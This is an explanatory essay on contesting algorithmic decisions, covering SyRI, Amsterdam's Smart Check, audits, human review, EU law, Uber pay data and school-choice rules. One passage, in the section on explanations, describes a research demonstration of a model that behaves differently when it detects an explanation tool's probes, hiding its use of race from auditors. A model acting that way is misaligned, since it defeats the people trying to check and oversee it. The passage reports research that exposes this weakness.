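The same court had already ruled on another Dutch system, the Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), in February 2020. SyRI let public bodies such as municipalities, the tax authority and the benefits agencies combine their records to look for fraud. A group of these bodies asked the social affairs minister to start a project. An agency then replaced the names in their files with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. The model assigned points to each warning sign, with more for less likely ones, and a total above a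 set threshold produced a possible hit. The state gave the example of two benefit recipients who had registered at different addresses but seemed to live at the same one.

Analysts at a government inspectorate decoded the hits, removed those they thought false and sent out the rest as risk reports. The public bodies could use a report for up to two years. Nobody had to tell people they were in a report, and they could find out only by asking to see a register they had little reason to know about.

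The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared facts. But it refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, even to the judges, arguing that citizens would change their behaviour to avoid detection. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges therefore couldn't check the state's description. They also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it.

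The court struck down the SyRI rules because they did not fairly balance fraud detection against the right to private life in Article 8 of the convention. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and it did not object to risk profiles as such. But the rules made 17 categories of data available, and the judges found it "hard to imagine" any personal data that these categories left out. Each participating body decided whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it started.

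The government had used SyRI only in what it called "problem districts". Critics argued that searching only in poor areas would uncover more irregularities there and so reinforce their bad reputation. The court saw a real risk that the system would link people to fraud on the basis of poverty or a migration background, but it could not establish whether SyRI had discriminated in this way because the model was secret.

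Civil rights organisations, supported by a trade union, won the case, but the court declared the claims of the two citizens who sued alongside them inadmissible. This fits the way the system worked, since people who don't know that a file exists can't challenge it, but an organisation can still challenge the rules that allow such files.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department knew much of this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. A caseworker read each application and could pass suspicious ones to investigators, who had the power to demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit them at home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the Smart Check model to make the first selection, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases.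 It also hoped to save €2.4 million and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection each year.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in how the city had chosen and judged those cases.

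Amsterdam gave journalists the model, its code and summary results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depends on the definition of fairness. These are its figures for an early version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
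| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. The last row suggests the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city decided to equalise the figures in the second row, reasoning that an unjustified investigation is a burden and that no group should carry more of it than another.

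Choosing one measure of fairness meant giving up others. Imagine two groups of 100 people, with 60 applications in the first and 50 in the second that need investigating. A model finds 80% of these in both groups, and a third of its flags are wrong in both. In the first group it makes 72 flags, including 24 of the 40 people who did nothing wrong. In the second it makes 60 flags, including 20 of the 50 people who did nothing wrong. A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, but an innocent person has a 60% chance of being flagged in the first and a 40% chance in the second. Better data can reduce the errors, but even a perfect model would flag the two groups at different rates.

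In the first serious test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the model didn't use nationality, it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they tended to make the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

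The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases that hadn't deserved it. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and a high score. Afterwards the two groups had nearly the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

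### The recipients' council and the pilot

The city had presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In response to the members' criticism, the developers used fewer inputs and dropped age. In March 2022 the Participation Council asked them in a letter to stop, but they did not. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, later described the Participation Council's contribution as "valuable input". The elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

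In mid-2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved attention. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports has a convincing explanation for the excess flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the threshold was too low for ordinary applications. The developers could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, since 1,600 applications leave fairly few wrongful flags in each group. Lighthouse Reports also admits a weakness in its analysis. Privacy law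 prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests themselves, and they couldn't fully reproduce the city's own earlier results.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The system's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register marks it as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

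### Was Amsterdam right to stop?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objects that dropping the model was also a decision to return to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. These are strong points. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff, so the test that led it to drop the model has not yet resulted in any known remedy for the caseworkers' bias.

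The critics don't dispute that the old system was unfair. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, says the council had always called it discriminatory. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes, facing hidden unfairness. He also questions whether a city should use past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do. Henk Kroon, who helps people with their claims, fears that officials will "hide themselves behind digital walls" when someone tries to correct an error.

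The council's 3% figure is inconclusive because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. But the city's defence is also incomplete. The city used fairness tests to decide how to distribute wrongful investigations between groups, after it had already decided that the goal was to select suspects better. Recipients wanted to discuss that goal, along with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and a duty to report every small change in their lives. More accurate flags would not have addressed these concerns. Similarly, Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that, in a study of benefit recipients' views, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

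Amsterdam nevertheless avoided the worst features of Robodebt. It tested the model before relying on it, compared it with the human process, gave outsiders the means to check the results and had an official who was willing to stop the project. Those choices protected applicants from a bad model, but applicants still had no say in whether the city should build a model at all.

### Automation that finds people to pay

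De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. In the fullest version of this idea, called automatic granting, an agency uses records it already holds to identify people who qualify and pays them without an application. Belgium has granted its reduced energy tariff this way for more than a decade. The federal economy ministry matches energy suppliers' customer lists against social security records and tells the suppliers which households qualify. Most of these households get the lower price without filling in a form.

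Amsterdam has taken a smaller step. Since July 2025 it has used a tool to process requests from people with low incomes and few savings for relief from municipal taxes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the algorithm selects requests that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision. Residents still have to apply, so the tool can speed up help for applicants but can't reach people who don't know about the relief or are afraid of the forms.

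Smart Check and the tax relief tool have the same operator and use similar information about income and assets, but the city built Smart Check to select people for investigation and the tax relief tool to select people for approval. Recipients gain money or time when the tax relief tool is correct. However, the city set the objective for both tools, and recipients have no more control over the tax relief tool than they had over Smart Check. A later administration could also use the same data for enforcement.

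Automatic granting depends on the kind of record linking that made SyRI so intrusive, although a tariff check needs far less data and can end with a simple yes or no. Mistakes are usually less harmful too. A Belgian household missing from the matched list pays the normal price until it proves its entitlement, so the ministry keeps a paper route open. Payments that the agency later takes back are more dangerous. Dutch childcare allowance also reached parents quickly and in advance, and it became a debt when officials changed their minds about who had been entitled to it.

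## What lets people see and challenge an algorithm's decisions?

To challenge an automated decision, a person has to learn that a computer was involved, find out what it did with their information, show what went wrong and reach someone who can fix it. Any of these steps can fail. People SyRI flagged usually didn't know there was anything to challenge, and people who received Robodebt notices could win appeals without getting the formula changed.

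### Code and registers

If people wrote a program's rules, an expert may need only the published code to find a serious fault. New York City's crime laboratory used its own software, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to calculate the strength of DNA evidence, and kept the code from defence lawyers. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams. Kirchner (2017) reported in ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* that Adams found the program dropping data from its calculations in ways the laboratory had not disclosed. The defendant could challenge the software without understanding its code, but only with the help of a lawyer, an expert and a judge willing to order its disclosure.

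Code reveals much less about a learned model than about hand-written rules. An operator can publish the training program but withhold the training data and the resulting numbers, which determine how the model treats different applicants. X publishes both code and data for Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, so outsiders can rerun the calculation, though few users have the skill.

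A register is a public list of the algorithms an organisation uses, usually with each one's purpose and data sources. It reveals which systems exist, and reading it takes no technical skill. Few benefit applicants will ever look at it, but journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians can search it for systems worth investigating.

The main weakness of public registers is that operators write the entries themselves. The British government announced in February 2024 that its departments would have to record their algorithmic tools publicly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register held only 33 records by January 2025. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still includes an accuracy claim that the pilot contradicted. Queensland's transport department could not have compiled a full list because it didn't know all the AI systems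 it was using. A duty to register is therefore worth little unless somebody looks for missing and outdated entries, such as by comparing the register with the government's software contracts.

### Explanations, and models simple enough to read

People who are refused a loan usually want a reason they can act on. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) proposed telling them what small change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender awards two points for every €1,000 of yearly income, deducts 15 for each missed payment and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with an income of €32,000 and one missed payment gets 49 points and is refused. The lender could truthfully say that the applicant would have been approved without the missed payment, or with an income of €37,500.

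An applicant who has never missed a payment now knows which record to dispute, even without technical knowledge. But the explanation doesn't show whether 15 points is a fair penalty for one late bill, and the lender chooses which of the two statements to give.

Complex learned models are harder to explain, and operators often use a second program to probe the model from outside. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how an operator could cheat. The altered copies tend to look different from real people's records, so the researchers built a model that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected a copy. LIME then tended to present the harmless rule as the reason for the model's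 decisions. People given this kind of explanation have to trust the operator who supplies it, unless an outsider can test the model too.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use models people can read. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS, whose formula is secret, to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. Rudin compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that a computer derived from Florida court data, which is about as accurate. The list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a formula using only age and the number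 of previous convictions was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS.

A lawyer can check a rule like this against a client's file in a minute. The lawyer can also object to the rule itself, for example because it treats a 19-year-old man worse than a 19-year-old woman with the same record. When a simple model does as well as a secret one, the public seems to gain little from the secrecy. This argument is strongest for decisions that use tables of well-defined facts, such as ages, convictions and payments. It is weaker for tasks such as recognising a phone in a photograph, which nobody has managed to do with three lines of rules.

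A readable model doesn't necessarily make its users better at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. Readability probably helps a lawyer searching one file for a mistake more than it helps a clerk who has to get through a hundred files.

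### Audits

An auditor can find patterns in a model's decisions by examining its results for thousands of people, even when the model is too complex for anyone to interpret. These patterns don't explain why the model made those decisions. Few affected people can do such an audit themselves, because it takes statistical skill and access to many other people's results. Amsterdam's tests of Smart Check are good evidence that audits can work, because they found bias both before and during the pilot and the city acted on the findings.

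New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that employers use to select staff, a public summary of the results and a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. That discretion is a serious defect, because applicants can't tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or ignoring the law.

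Engin and colleagues also point out that an operator can disclose how a system is supposed to decide without letting anyone check that it does. A regulator might receive hundreds of pages about a model and still be unable to run it. Auditors need access to the model or its actual results, and they need to be independent of whoever pays them.

Even a good audit may leave an individual with nothing to appeal. The Smart Check tests showed that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, but they did not identify which women were wrongly flagged.

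### Why human review often fails

Review by a person appeals to lawmakers because anyone can ask for it without understanding the software. The algorithm stays opaque to the public, who rely on the reviewer to understand it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green thinks the policies also do harm, because they let governments adopt faulty algorithms and then blame the person who was meant to catch the errors.

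In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The workers did worse than the score alone, and couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. Professional expertise helps, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI, and made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

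The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County's child-protection model. A technical fault made the model show some wrong scores to the staff who decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even when overriding the model required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the online workers, they could compare the score with their own information, including what the caller had told them.

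*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which found that people deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made these civil servants more careful, in which case their caution may fade.

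A legal requirement for human review is not enough on its own. Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the model, enough time to consider it, and authority to disagree without being punished for slowing the queue. The Dutch tax officials who checked high-scoring childcare applications did not even have the reasons for the scores. An agency could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

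### What European law gives people in December 2026

The main European right against automated decisions is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

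Courts have made it harder for an organisation to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had been involved, but the court found their part to be little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

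The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, SCHUFA would not have been treated as making a decision, and the bank could not have explained the score to the applicant. The judges ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

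In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the same court ruled on what explanation people are owed. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in intelligible form, which procedure and principles were actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but the company could show how different data would have changed the result (the counterfactual method). A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

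Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on many of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in credit, recruitment and public benefits. People can ask the organisation that used the system what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if the decision was only partly automated, so it covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

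However, lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. EU governments confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*), and the amendment took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so people may have little practical use for it until those duties start.

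No amendment to Article 22 itself has become law. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen several EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that the member states' first compromise draft left the change out. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the European Parliament to settle its own in February. The two sides must then negotiate, so the final wording is still open.

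Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request.

### Reasons for keeping some things secret

Governments often argue that people will cheat if they know how a system works, as the Dutch state did about SyRI. The risk depends on what the system measures. People can't change their age to suit a model, and if publishing a lender's rules leads more people to pay their bills on time, the lender benefits. The risk is greater when a signal is easy to fake. If a tax agency announced that it never checked deductions below €500, it would soon receive many false claims just under that amount. This justifies keeping an audit threshold confidential, but not hiding the kinds of data a system uses, its error rates or the groups it flags most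 often, and certainly not keeping the model from judges.

Companies also invoke trade secrets. Houston's school district used software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The software company would not disclose its code, so teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their union's claim of unfair procedure to proceed. The judge reasoned that the company could keep its code secret, but the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The district later settled. The judge's reasoning is a sensible answer to the trade-secret objection wherever a government is the customer, since a government can choose not to buy software it can't explain.

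Privacy is a harder problem because auditors need records about many people, most of whom haven't agreed to be studied. Amsterdam dealt with this by having city staff run the journalists' tests, but this made the results harder to verify. Even people who receive only their own data can get far too much of it to be useful.

### How Uber drivers pooled their records

Uber drivers in Britain have a legal right to a copy of their data, which typically arrives as 40 to 45 files from different parts of the company's systems. One driver can do little with this information. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for app-based workers, requested data on behalf of hundreds of drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used 258 of the responses, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, to study how Uber pays its drivers.

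Uber used to base British fares on time and distance and keep a fixed commission, most recently 25%. It began introducing dynamic pricing in February 2023, starting in London. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on location, time, the chance of a cancellation and factors that Uber doesn't disclose. The company also removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

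The Oxford-led team spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange and asked 15 drivers in a workshop what the study should measure. The researchers calculated pay using two definitions of working time. Uber counts the journey to a pickup and the trip itself, while an employment tribunal, later backed by the UK Supreme Court, also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. Because the files contained no trip IDs, the researchers had to match fares with payments by timestamp to find Uber's share of each fare.

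| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, waiting included (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, waiting excluded (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's hourly takings after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, and they include the money drivers had to spend on fuel, insurance and maintenance. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

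Uber's average share stayed at 25%, as the company had said. But it took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, which an average of percentages doesn't show. On one £10 fare and one £40 fare, a fixed 25% gives Uber £12.50 in total. If it takes 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one, its average share is still 25%, but it gets £17. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

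Some of the results are stronger than others. Hourly pay fell by 14% with waiting time included but by only 3% without it, so most of the loss came from drivers spending more time without a passenger. Uber may have recruited more drivers than it had work for, as workshop participants suspected, and that would have hurt drivers under the old pricing too. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The rise in Uber's hourly takings is also hard to interpret, because the earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, includes the pandemic. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting the figure for inflation.

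The claim that pay became unpredictable has the weakest support. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, while one trained on 2022 scored minus 54 on 2023. But a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, when dynamic pricing was fully in place. If the old patterns had stopped working, this model should have failed too. Changes in how Uber recorded its data may partly explain the erratic scores. Those changes had already left the researchers without usable figures on Uber's share of fares for a year from February 2022.

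The sample is another limitation. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and those who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be unhappier with the company than most. This possible bias matters less for the finding about expensive fares, because a driver's opinion of Uber doesn't change what the passenger paid.

In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), an Uber spokesperson said the company did not recognise the study's figures. The spokesperson said British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on a year earlier, and received a weekly breakdown of their earnings and Uber's. Neither point answers the study's main findings. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or they drive for longer, and weekly figures don't show which trips Uber took the most from. Uber could settle much of the argument by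 giving independent researchers trip records for a random sample of drivers.

Britain's union federation, the TUC, uses the study as evidence that workers can't see, influence or meaningfully challenge how apps set their pay. The drivers did see part of it, but only afterwards and with two years of expert help, and they had no power to change the pricing. A similar American project had a more direct result. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers to support a campaign for a bill. Passengers had paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 of that before tips. Binns and colleagues credit the project with influencing a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

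The legal basis for such audits may weaken in the EU. The Digital Omnibus would also change Article 12 of the GDPR, which the campaign group Liberties warns would make it harder for people to get their data from companies. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study reached a similar conclusion about the package's effect on workers. If a company could more easily refuse campaigners' requests, it could prevent this kind of audit without changing its algorithm.

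### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU has also given platform workers specific rights, so that they depend less on individual requests. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and that companies use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to write the following rules into national law.

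- If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee. The platform has to prove otherwise.
- Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what those systems take into account.
- They may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations.
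- A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can demand an explanation of significant decisions and a review, with a written answer within two weeks.
- Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

The directive suits problems like the Uber drivers' better than Article 22 does. It gives workers' representatives information about the whole system, while individual drivers see only their own trips. Its rules on human review also cover decisions that software only supports. On large platforms, representatives can bring in an expert at the company's expense. But the directive doesn't give workers a veto over how a platform sets pay, and because it is EU law, it doesn't help British drivers.

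Most workers in the EU don't have these rights yet either. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*; Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, that Malta and Cyprus already had rules on platform workers' employment status, and that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Unions told Stawiska's outlet that some governments intend to weaken their existing labour laws.

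Germany was among the states that missed the deadline. Its upper house, the Bundesrat, had urged the government to produce a bill and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted labour in the industry. Subcontracting can make an app's decisions harder to challenge, because a rider formally employed by a small subcontractor may have nobody to complain to who can change the app.

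### Power used before there is a decision to appeal

Explanations and appeals come after an algorithm has produced a result, when its designers have already chosen what to measure, which errors to tolerate and whom to examine. Nouws (2026), in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, argues that these design choices are where power becomes arbitrary. Like Gritsenko and Wood, Nouws sees discretion passing from front-line officials to designers, and adds that if the design process has no basis in democracy and the rule of law, the system will be undemocratic and a means of using power arbitrarily.

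Nouws uses "algorithmic Kafka" to describe citizens trapped in a digital bureaucracy with no idea how to solve the problems it causes them. The thesis defines the system to include the organisation and its staff as well as the software. Civil servants who write the policy or set the budget are therefore designers too, although many don't see themselves that way and so underestimate their influence. A claimant who appeals can reach the official who signed the letter, but seldom the people who decided months earlier that a yearly average was good enough.

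Nouws wants public bodies to change how they design systems, for example by making someone responsible for the whole system and building checks and balances into the process. The thesis tests these proposals in a simulation. This can show whether people understand and use them, but not whether public bodies would keep them when a minister demands quick savings.

The argument explains why better appeals would not have satisfied the benefit recipients who opposed building Smart Check, since proving that one flag was wrong doesn't overturn the decision to build the system. But Nouws's claim that a bad process *will* produce arbitrary power is too strong, since a careless process can occasionally produce a fair rule. People can also sometimes challenge a system's design later. Courts ruled against both SyRI and Robodebt's averaging, but only after the systems had been running for years. People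 who can examine and dispute a rule before anyone applies it can make their case before it does harm.

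## When does a published selection rule take power from insiders?

When a city's best schools have more applicants than places, the city can publish the exact admission rule before anyone applies. Such a rule usually sorts children by a few recorded facts, such as an address or a sibling at the school, and breaks ties with random numbers, without using a learned model. Parents can read the rule and object to it in advance, which people caught up in Robodebt or SyRI could not do. But a readable rule can still favour insiders, in this case the families who know how to use it to their advantage.

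### Three children and three schools

Until 2005, Boston assigned school places by a method that economists call the Boston mechanism. It gave out as many places as it could to children who had ranked a school first, and only then turned to second choices. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ana and Ben both rank X first, Y second and Z third, while Cal ranks Y, then X, then Z. The school authority has also set an order of priority at each school. At X it is Ben, Cal, Ana, and at Y it is Ana, Ben, Cal. If all three families are honest, the Boston mechanism works like this:

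1. The software looks only at first choices. Ana and Ben both want X, and Ben gets it because he has the higher priority. Nobody else put Y first, so Cal gets Y.
2. The software turns to Ana's second choice, Y, which is already full.
3. Ana gets Z.

Ana had the highest priority at Y, but it didn't help her because she had ranked Y second. If her parents pretend that Y is her favourite, she gets the place in the first step instead of Cal, who ends up at Z.

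Deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, uses the same lists and priorities but makes every place provisional until the end.

1. The algorithm tries each child at their first choice. Ben gets a provisional place at X, Cal gets one at Y, and X rejects Ana.
2. The algorithm tries Ana at Y. Cal's place there is only provisional, so the algorithm compares the two children, and Ana takes the seat because she has the higher priority.
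3. Cal tries X next but has lower priority there than Ben.
4. Cal gets Z. No rejected child is left to place, so all the places become final.

| Rule and Ana's list | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism, honest list | Z | X | Y |
| Boston mechanism, Y ranked first | Y | X | Z |
| Deferred acceptance, honest list | Y | X | Z |

Under deferred acceptance, Ana can try for X without hurting her chance at Y, because Y will consider her with her full priority even if someone else applied there first. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof, meaning that no family can get a better place by submitting a false ranking. This is guaranteed only if families can list as many schools as they like.

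### Why Boston changed its rule

Some Boston parents understood the old mechanism well. A parents' group in the west of the city advised its members to put a popular school first and a "safe" one second. The school department's guide told families to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice". In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) looked for signs of this behaviour in applications for the 2001–02 school year. 151 families ranked the Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, first and only 45 ranked it second. Those 45 wasted a choice, because first-choice applicants had already filled the school.

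Parents seem to have learned from neighbours how to rank schools strategically. The Hernandez school took children from the whole city and had 42 seats. It received 115 first choices, yet 84 families ranked it second, which gave them no chance of a place there. The economists suggest that parents who wanted a local school could learn from neighbours with older children, while parents looking further afield had fewer people to ask.

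Families who used a poor strategy to rank schools could end up with none of the schools on their list. In all, 202 elementary applicants got none of their listed schools, and the economists could examine 159 of these cases. In 64% of the 159, the child would have got a listed school if the parents had removed oversubscribed schools from the top of the list. The economists changed one child's list at a time, but good advice couldn't have helped all of these children at once, because a seat one child gained could have been taken from another child.

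By the city's headline figures, between 77% and 86% of applicants, depending on the grade, got the school they had put first. Some of them had put a school first only because they could get into it, so the figures overstated how many got the school they most wanted. When the economists ran deferred acceptance on the same elementary school lists, the share getting their stated first choice fell slightly, from 77.9% to 73.7%. Boston therefore had to prepare the public for a better rule that might produce worse-looking numbers.

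School officials invited the economists to advise them in October 2003, after the *Boston Globe* reported the mechanism's flaws. Superintendent Thomas Payzant later argued that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise or do it badly. The Boston School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance in July 2005. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues had proposed the change, so their paper is partly an advocate's account. It is good evidence that some families were gaming the old rule and others were losing out, but the data could not show how many had hidden their true preferences or how much the new rule would benefit anyone.

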